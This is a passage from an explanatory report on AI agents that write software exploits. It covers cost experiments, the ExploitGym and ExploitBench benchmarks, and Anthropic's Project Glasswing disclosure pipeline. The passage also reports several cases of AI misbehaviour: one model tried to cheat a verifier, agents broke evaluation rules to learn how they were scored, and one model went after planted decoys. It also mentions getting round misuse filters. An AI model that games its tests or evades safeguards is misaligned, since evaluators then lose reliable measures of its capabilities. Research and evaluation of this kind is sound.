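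Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, a legitimate job with the same difficulty. These engineers keep large online services running, and they too can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a live service's database. If companies begin to sell agents that do this job without supervision, Heelan thinks similar agents could probably work inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the job. The sale of such agents would be an indirect sign at best, since an engineer's agent has the owner's permission and doesn't need to hide.

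### The role of the verifier

Heelan's verifiers relied on things that QuickJS cannot normally do, such as making a network connection. In the scenarios that required a command window, a separate program waited for a connection, and if one arrived, the exploit must have worked. Heelan also caught one of the models trying to cheat, according to heise online.

Fang and colleagues could check their results by hand because they had only 15 flaws and five tries at each. The CVE-Genie researchers first reviewed a small sample by hand and found problems such as fake exploits and attacks on dummy software. They then had a second model look for these problems. Using a model for this makes large tests possible, but a convincing fake can fool the model in a way that it cannot fool Heelan's waiting program.

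Feedback from running code also helps explain why people's experiences of AI in security differed so much. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 often asked a chatbot to read a file and write a vulnerability report. Many of the reports were wrong and flooded the programs that pay for reported flaws. An agent that has to make its exploit work catches many of these mistakes before anyone else sees them.

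Some flaws are much harder to verify. If a photo-sharing site shows a private album to the wrong visitor, nothing crashes and no unexpected code runs, so a verifier can detect the problem only if someone has specified who may see the album. Industrialisation should therefore come first for flaws with unmistakable effects, such as running an attacker's code. It still depends on someone who can design a good verifier. A group may need fewer skilled people, but a mistake by one of them could spoil thousands of runs.

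### Harder targets

Heelan warned that QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, which have at least ten times as much code. Anthropic soon provided evidence from Firefox. It gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws that the model had found in the browser and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, produced working exploits for two of the flaws. CyberInsider reported that both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences. Finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them.

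Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, then tested a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Without source code, the model produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. The team checked each exploit by rebuilding it and running it on a fresh machine, and used a second model to look for signs of cheating.

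| Task | Model | Cost | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws, with descriptions | GPT-4 | $3.52 per run | 40% of runs | $8.80 |
| Hardest QuickJS scenario | GPT-5.2 | About $150 | 1 | About $150 |
| Firefox flaws | Opus 4.6 | About $4,000 | 2 | About $2,000 |
| Windows kernel patches | Claude Mythos Preview | $15,700 | 8 | About $2,000 |

The price rises steeply with the target's difficulty, so Heelan's $50 is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a browser or an operating system. But even $2,000 would pay for only one week of an expert's time at the hourly rate Fang and colleagues assumed.

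Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now turn a month's patches into exploits with "no specialized expertise." Their test doesn't quite show this, because the team had prepared the test machine, the comparisons of old and new code, and the scripts that the agent used. An attacker without the skills to prepare these would have to get a similar set-up from someone else, though one set-up would work for many patches.

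Heelan's other caveat was that the agents had defeated mitigations through known weaknesses and gaps in how real systems apply them, not by discovering new, general methods. He pointed out that human exploit writers usually do the same, so this hardly affects his argument about cost. It does matter to defenders, because closing a known gap could stop many automatic exploits at once. The experiment gives no reason to think that the agents could have found an entirely new method to replace one lost in this way.

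### How much more computing buys

Computing can become the main limit only if using more of it keeps bringing more success. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with the security company Irregular, using hacking tasks that neither had made public. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI later found that the newest models improved further with more than 100 million.

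Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens, and the five after that would take another 100 million.

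Longer runs can also raise the cost per success. With a very small token budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost at first, but past a certain point the cost rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knew where that point was could stop hopeless runs early, so a cost measured at one fixed token limit may be more than an attacker needs to spend.

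*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) extends Heelan's argument to defenders. If attackers can buy exploits with tokens, a software maker has to spend more on finding them than the attackers will. The essay compares this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency computers compete by doing huge numbers of calculations. Widely used open-source software might then become safer than a company's own code, because many companies could share the cost of testing it.

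The programmer antirez objected that proof of work always succeeds eventually, while a search for flaws may not. After enough attempts, a model has tried nearly every idea it can generate, and more tokens only repeat earlier ones. In antirez's trials, a weaker model never identified how several small errors in the OpenBSD operating system combined into one serious flaw. Antirez concluded that the advantage would go to whoever had the best model first.

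The evidence supports much of this objection. Xiao and colleagues also tested six models on 18 Firefox patches, with the same limit of three million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, Opus 4.8 produced two, and two other models produced one each. The limit was low, so the weaker models might have done better with more tokens, but money alone did not make up the difference here. Heelan's argument allows for this, since he requires a model with enough basic skill to search well. His conclusion needs a small change, because an attacker needs access to a capable model as well as the money to run it.

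### Live networks

Some evidence suggests that more computing also helps agents succeed inside networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same steady gains from larger computing budgets on two simulated networks, with no sign of levelling off. One was a corporate network that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours to attack, and Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

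*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or nearly $42,000 per success. That is probably too high, because it implies a price of $125 per million tokens, compared with about $1 per million in Heelan's runs. Even at a tenth of the price, the agent would cost more than paying an expert $50 an hour for 20 hours. The agent could also fail seven times without consequences, which an intruder in a real network usually can't do.

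Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking agent achieved much less when other agents defended the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, they ran the attacker on practice networks, first alone and then against defending agents. It achieved between 41 and 100 percent of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0 and 55 percent with them. In one military exercise, it took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one.

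Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security models or practice networks, so they have an interest in the result. The defending agents both watched for intruders and made the machines' settings more secure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Part of the drop may therefore come from routine maintenance rather than the risk of detection that Heelan had in mind.

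## Measuring exploitation by AI agents: ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Heelan's costs came from one flaw, and Anthropic's tests on Windows and Firefox covered 39 patches in total, which is too few to show how often agents succeed on flaws in general. In May 2026 two research groups published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) that come closer to showing this. *ExploitGym*, by Wang and colleagues, records whether an agent can exploit each of 898 real flaws. *ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026), records how far agents get with each of 41 flaws. David Brumley had also worked on the 2008 patch study, AEG and Mayhem.

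Many earlier benchmarks tested only whether an agent could cause a crash. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a flaw, and succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw. The best early score was about 20 percent, according to Lee and Brumley. In 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 81.8 percent and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for security work, reached 85.6 percent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell strong models apart. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this had hidden how much better Claude Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

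### What ExploitGym asks of an agent

Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video converters and encryption libraries. Another 185 are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Developers had patched all of them before the researchers added them to the set.

The agent gets one two-hour attempt at each flaw, starting with the input that triggers it. It can practise on its own copy of the program, then attack a separate target that holds the protected secret, and it can reset that target whenever an attack breaks it. The agent can install standard software, but it can't look up a published exploit because the researchers blocked almost all internet access.

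An agent that fetches the secret passes only if a second AI agent judges that it used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that had used a different flaw. Anthropic carried out the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge assessed them, so those two scores may be slightly too high.

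### Scores without mitigations

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations off and ran the models without their developers' misuse filters. The last column of the table shows how many of the exploited flaws each agent could exploit again with mitigations on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Again with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
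| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

Three other models solved 12 tasks or fewer. GPT-5.5 exploited about 14 percent of the flaws in ordinary programs. Most of those flaws came from the CyberGym collection, and GPT-5.5 could trigger 82 percent of the flaws in that collection. The two sets differ, but such a large gap suggests that most of the difficulty is in turning a crash into a working exploit.

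The models differed most clearly on the kernel tasks. Every program on the machine shares the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on these tasks, although it solved fewer tasks overall.

GPT-5.5 fetched the secret in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a flaw other than the one supplied. The agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they were studying and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the supplied flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 226 against 210 if every fetched secret counts, regardless of the flaw used. A maintainer deciding whether to repair a particular flaw needs the lower figures, which count only exploits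 of the supplied flaw. The totals for all fetched secrets are closer to what an attacker cares about, though the tests used old versions of the software, which may have had other flaws that were already public.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so the percentages are easy to misread. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks, or 17 percent. After adding longer, six-hour runs for two of the Claude models, Wang and colleagues counted 239 flaws that at least one agent had exploited. Mythos Preview therefore exploited at most two thirds of the exploitable flaws, and a smaller share if there were others that every agent missed.

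Models can also score low for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even with the filters off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, GPT-5.5 solved nothing, and in 88 percent of tasks the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. The scores in the table therefore describe what the models could do for someone who had special access or had found a way round the filters.

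### What mitigations changed

The researchers then repeated the solved tasks with standard defences enabled. Ordinary programs had ASLR and stack canaries, which are secret values that a program places next to important data and checks later to see whether an overflow has overwritten them. V8 had ASLR and its sandbox, which separates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects from the rest of the browser. The kernel had its own form of ASLR and a restriction on the requests that unprivileged programs can make to it.

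With mitigations turned on, Mythos Preview lost 71 percent of its exploits, GPT-5.5 lost 83 percent, GPT-5.4 lost 94 percent, and the weaker models lost all of theirs. Mitigations still stop most automatic exploits, but they protect least against the strongest models. The effect varied by target. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits but only 25 of its 107 exploits for ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 did best on the kernel, where it kept 8 of 22. As in Heelan's experiment, the agents often relied on known weaknesses in the defences.

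This comparison probably overstates how many exploits the mitigations stopped. An agent that solved a task once might fail on a second try even under the same conditions, and the researchers did not repeat the tasks with mitigations off to measure this. The number of exploits that worked with mitigations on may also be too low, because the agents did not retry the tasks they had failed. A fairer test would run every task several times under both conditions, at several times the cost.

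### The cost of a success

On the tasks it solved, GPT-5.5 used an average of $22.99 worth of computing. The average over all 898 tasks was $34.55, partly because an agent stops when it succeeds and may continue to the time limit when it doesn't. The cost per success is the whole bill divided by the number of successes:

$34.55 × 898 ÷ 120 = about $259

The same calculation gives these results for the other two models in the table above whose costs Wang and colleagues published:

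| Model | Average for solved tasks | Average for all tasks | Whole bill | Solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $31,026 | 120 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $22,836 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $19,540 | 15 | $1,303 |

Opus 4.6 costs five times as much as GPT-5.5 when failed tasks are included, because it spent most of its budget on tasks it never solved. It looks like the cheapest model, at about a third of GPT-5.5's price, when only solved tasks are counted, because it solved only easy tasks and finished them quickly. The first column counts only solved tasks, so it would lead someone to choose the wrong model for sorting bugs.

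The $259 figure applies only with mitigations off. The 21 exploits that also worked with mitigations on required the original $31,026 round first, so each cost at least $1,477. This is close to the roughly $2,000 that Anthropic's Windows and Firefox exploits cost. Jaeho Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) reports a similar cost for complete browsers. Lee used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

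Much of the money spent in *ExploitGym* went to flaws that may have been impossible to exploit, so an attacker who tried only promising flaws could pay less per exploit. A maintainer can't skip flaws as freely, because they need to find out which ones are dangerous.

### How far each agent got

*ExploitGym* gives the same score to an agent that never gets past the crash and one that fails at the last step. Lee and Brumley wanted to tell such agents apart. Brumley wrote on the blog of Bugcrowd, a security company, that some articles had called Mythos the end of human work on application security and others had called it overhyped. People kept asking his opinion, so he decided to gather data.

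*ExploitBench* divides exploitation into 16 abilities, grouped into five stages. The agent first has to run the code that the patch changed, then trigger the flaw. Next, it has to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, and then outside it. In the last stage, it takes over the program and runs its own code.

All 41 flaws are in V8 and were reported in 2024 or later, and the mitigations are turned on. The agent receives the patch but no trigger input, so it starts with much the same information as the 2008 system. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Every model gets three runs at each flaw, and the main score counts its best result at each stage.

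Ordinary programs grade the exploits, without an AI judge. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader runs the test three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and the exploit has to pass all three. This excludes exploits that work only by luck, including some that an attacker might still find useful.

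| Flaws, out of 41, on which the model... | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran the patched code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| gained control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| gained control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 would both have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, but scoring by stage shows that Opus 4.7 got as far as the sandbox on 12 flaws, while Haiku 4.5 rarely produced even a crash. None of the eight publicly available models ran its own code in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used it through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

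The two benchmarks are therefore useful for different decisions. *ExploitGym* estimates how often an agent will succeed across a large and varied set of flaws. *ExploitBench* shows which defence stops an agent, here the sandbox, and how soon a better model might get past it. Even when an agent fails, the *ExploitBench* result helps a maintainer prioritise flaws, because one that let the agent control memory inside the sandbox is more urgent than one it could barely trigger.

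The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages. The code involved is fairly self-contained. They rarely triggered flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine instructions while a page is running. Understanding these flaws requires following the code through several rounds of optimisation. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types.

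Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning and would not have gone much further with more turns. Their stronger evidence is that failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They also write that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their figures for Mythos Preview rise much more slowly. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview first gained control over memory within about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

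In a second version of the test, the grading system sent the agent reminders, for example when the agent was running out of turns. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors cut short more of its runs. Mythos Preview went from 18 full successes to 16. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its results, gives a total of 21 for Mythos Preview, counting each flaw on which it succeeded in either version.

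These successes were expensive. A run of Mythos Preview cost $203.93 on average, so 123 runs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives a total of $36,428, which matches the version with reminders and works out to nearly $2,300 per flaw. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind in the current version of V8.

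With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 percent of the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench* but only 9 percent of those in *ExploitGym*. The difference comes at least partly from the benchmarks' rules. *ExploitBench* supplied the patch and allowed three runs, while *ExploitGym* required the agent to solve a task with mitigations off before trying it with them on.

### Scores since May

Models improved quickly after the two benchmarks appeared. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives the following scores, again for models without their usual safeguards. The third row shows scores on a new set of 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

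| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitBench* | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| *ExploitGym* | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| New V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |

Scores on *ExploitBench* reached the ceiling less than four months after its publication, so it can no longer measure progress among the best models. Something similar has happened to AISI's practice networks. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.

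If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4 percent on *ExploitGym* means it exploited about 381 flaws, far more than the 239 that all the May models exploited between them. But OpenAI ran its two models without a time limit, so the result isn't directly comparable with the two-hour scores. OpenAI says removing the limit made little difference because both models work quickly. Specialised training may matter a great deal. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent, nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra, although it was built on a much weaker general model.

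### Memory and skill

All the flaws in both benchmarks were public, and some had published explanations or exploits that a model could have read in training. The *ExploitBench* grader blocks the simplest kind of copying, because a memory address taken from an old exploit is wrong in the next round. It gave no credit to 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. But it can't detect when a model has remembered the general plan of an attack and rebuilt the details.

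At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain as memorization. The public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who wrote *ExploitBench* with Brumley, had once discussed the approach the model used with the developer of an earlier exploit. Lee recalled, in a comment quoted by Cheng and colleagues, that the two "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about it.

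OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI built the set of 20 new flaws because it was worried about memorisation. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent on the new set, but the scores don't show how much of the drop came from memorisation, because the new test was also harder. Agents had to attack official releases of Chrome as well as V8 on its own, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. The 39 percent score is still the better guide to how the model would perform on flaws that nobody has written about yet. During the test, the model also found and used two zero-days, whose details it could not have read anywhere.

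### Time, turns and supplied help

The results under the two-hour limit understate what the strongest model could do. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end. A time limit also favours models that run on fast computers. In two hours or less, the models averaged from 54 to 444 requests per task.

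Lee and Brumley limited turns instead to remove this advantage, but a turn limit penalises a model that works in many small steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent on OpenAI's new V8 flaws with the 300-turn limit and 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits, still far below GPT-6 Astra's 39 percent.

Both benchmarks also give the agent information that a real attacker might lack, with trigger inputs in *ExploitGym* and patches in *ExploitBench*. The trigger inputs probably matter less than they once did, since the best models can write their own for most of the flaws in CyberGym. The patches are a realistic starting point for n-days, though some include a test that already triggers the flaw. Neither benchmark requires the agent to produce a useful payload, avoid detection, or attack a machine whose software version it doesn't know. Lee and Brumley warn against treating the scores as the success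 rate of real attacks.

The evidence about well-defended targets is mixed. OpenAI's experts found that GPT-6 Astra could discover new flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that took over the machine when someone opened a file. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened".

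Agents may also attack the test instead of the target. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken rules mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI then placed decoys in the systems surrounding the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks to see whether a model would go after them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

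## Repairing software before release: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had seen what Mythos Preview could do before either benchmark appeared, and decided not to release the model to the public. Its ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons, according to Cheng and colleagues. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that make or maintain important software through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

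### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described about a month of tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Outsiders could not check most of this because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents, for some of the reports. A hash does not reveal a report's contents, but anyone who later sees the report can use the hash to confirm that it has not changed.

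The clearest evidence came from comparisons with Opus 4.6. In the Firefox experiment where Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though those were successful attempts, not separate flaws. In another test, both models had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs by exploiting flaws that nobody had repaired.

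The model found a flaw in software that keeps customers of a cloud service apart from one another, but could not turn it into a working exploit. The team thought that a 16-year-old flaw the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would also be hard to exploit. But without help, the model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system.

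Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This makes the 2011 warning by Avgerinos and colleagues about untrained attackers much more plausible. However, as employees of the company that built the model, the engineers may have had tools that outsiders lack.

Carlini and colleagues expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers had. They were less confident about the next few years and thought attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies released the models carelessly.

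### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations could also use the model on their own software and on open-source projects. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which could pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws. It gave a much smaller sum, $4 million, to open-source organisations, where people had to review those patches.

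In June, according to Anderson (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power and water suppliers. By then, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month and combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some early tests used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

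Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Glasswing had also given companies a lot of money to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the model examined curl, which other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it did better than those tools.

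Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws lay more in accuracy. Mythos Preview could often write an exploit for a suspected flaw, which showed that the flaw was real and how serious it was. Avgerinos and colleagues had proposed using exploits this way for Debian's bugs. This saves reviewers time even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

### Safeguards and trusted access

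Anthropic planned to release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Such safeguards have trouble separating attackers from defenders, because both may ask for the same exploit, so developers also check who is asking. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer a comparable model only to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

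In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its own scheme for verified security professionals. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the combined scheme has three levels of access. All three include Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks.

The Chinese company Z.ai used a temporary version of this approach for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would give selected security partners early access and delay the public release of the model's weights for two weeks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, so a developer can no longer control who uses the model after publishing them.

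### From discovery to installation

Suppose a Claude model finds the overlong-caption flaw in an open-source photo viewer. The finding joins a list of candidates for review. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the viewer's maintainer. Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding, and the maintainer normally has 90 days to release a patch before Anthropic publishes the details. If the patch arrives in time, Anthropic waits up to another 45 days to let people install it. The whole process can take 135 days from the report, plus the candidate's wait for review.

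Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that shows how many findings have reached each stage. It covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
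| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most findings had not passed the first stage. At least 28,000 candidates had received no outside review and had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, described human review as the company's bottleneck. At that time, the company had just over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had roughly 9,000 more candidates but had completed only a few hundred more reviews.

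After review, confirmed findings join a second queue to be reported. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers received only 1,862 reports by this route. Maintainers already knew about some of the others or were unlikely to fix them. Anthropic acknowledges that many more were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

Maintainers then have to patch the flaws, and they had patched about 12 percent of those reported to them. That figure makes them look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. An earlier count gives a better idea of the delay. By 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the dashboard, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no patch after more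 than five months. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

Delays can continue after a maintainer releases a patch. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* points out that large companies often install patches on fixed schedules, tied to release windows and quarterly reviews. Carlini and colleagues advised users to turn on automatic updates and treat security patches as urgent. They also wanted software makers to release fixes as soon as they were ready, preferably without requiring a restart, much as Bambenek had recommended in 2008.

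Companies that repair their own products seem to have fixed flaws faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual. Firefox 150, released in April, included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to the technology site devtake. These companies have paid staff to write patches, and they decide when to ship them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may receive reports from several AI companies at once.

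### The dispute over the count

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Glasswing since its launch and doubts many of Anthropic's claims. He works partly from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding's hash and status. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to maintainers that were not marked as fixed in the ledger.

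Garrity called the result "a staggering failure" and compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6 percent. This comparison is unfair to maintainers because it includes flaws that nobody had reported to them. About 4 percent of the findings that had reached a maintainer were marked as fixed in the ledger.

Even that is probably too low, because the dashboard counted 629 patches on the same day. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar mismatch two months earlier, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping, but more likely the ledger reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. Over those two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

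According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. By that definition, Garrity was also wrong to treat the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Flaws that somebody else had already reported are listed as "withdrawn", which had 419 entries, though some were withdrawn for other reasons, such as a correction to a report. Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

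His criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 percent for real flaws includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or would not fix, so it overstates how many reports are useful. The model also rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Among the flaws that had both ratings in September, the model had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In April, experts hired by Anthropic had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89 percent of the reports they checked. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, which may explain part of the difference.

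The burden on maintainers may grow as Anthropic sends out more findings that no outside expert has checked. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results straight to maintainers who sign up. Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. The 94.2 percent figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, so maintainers can infer little from it about the scanner's results. Curl is also an unusually hard test, because so many people and tools have already checked its code.

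The German site KIberblick compared Garrity's figures with the dashboard and found that only part of the criticism was justified. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither source shows what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The ledger is therefore good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but it can't show whether Glasswing as a whole has failed. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on 11 November.

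### When a rumour is enough

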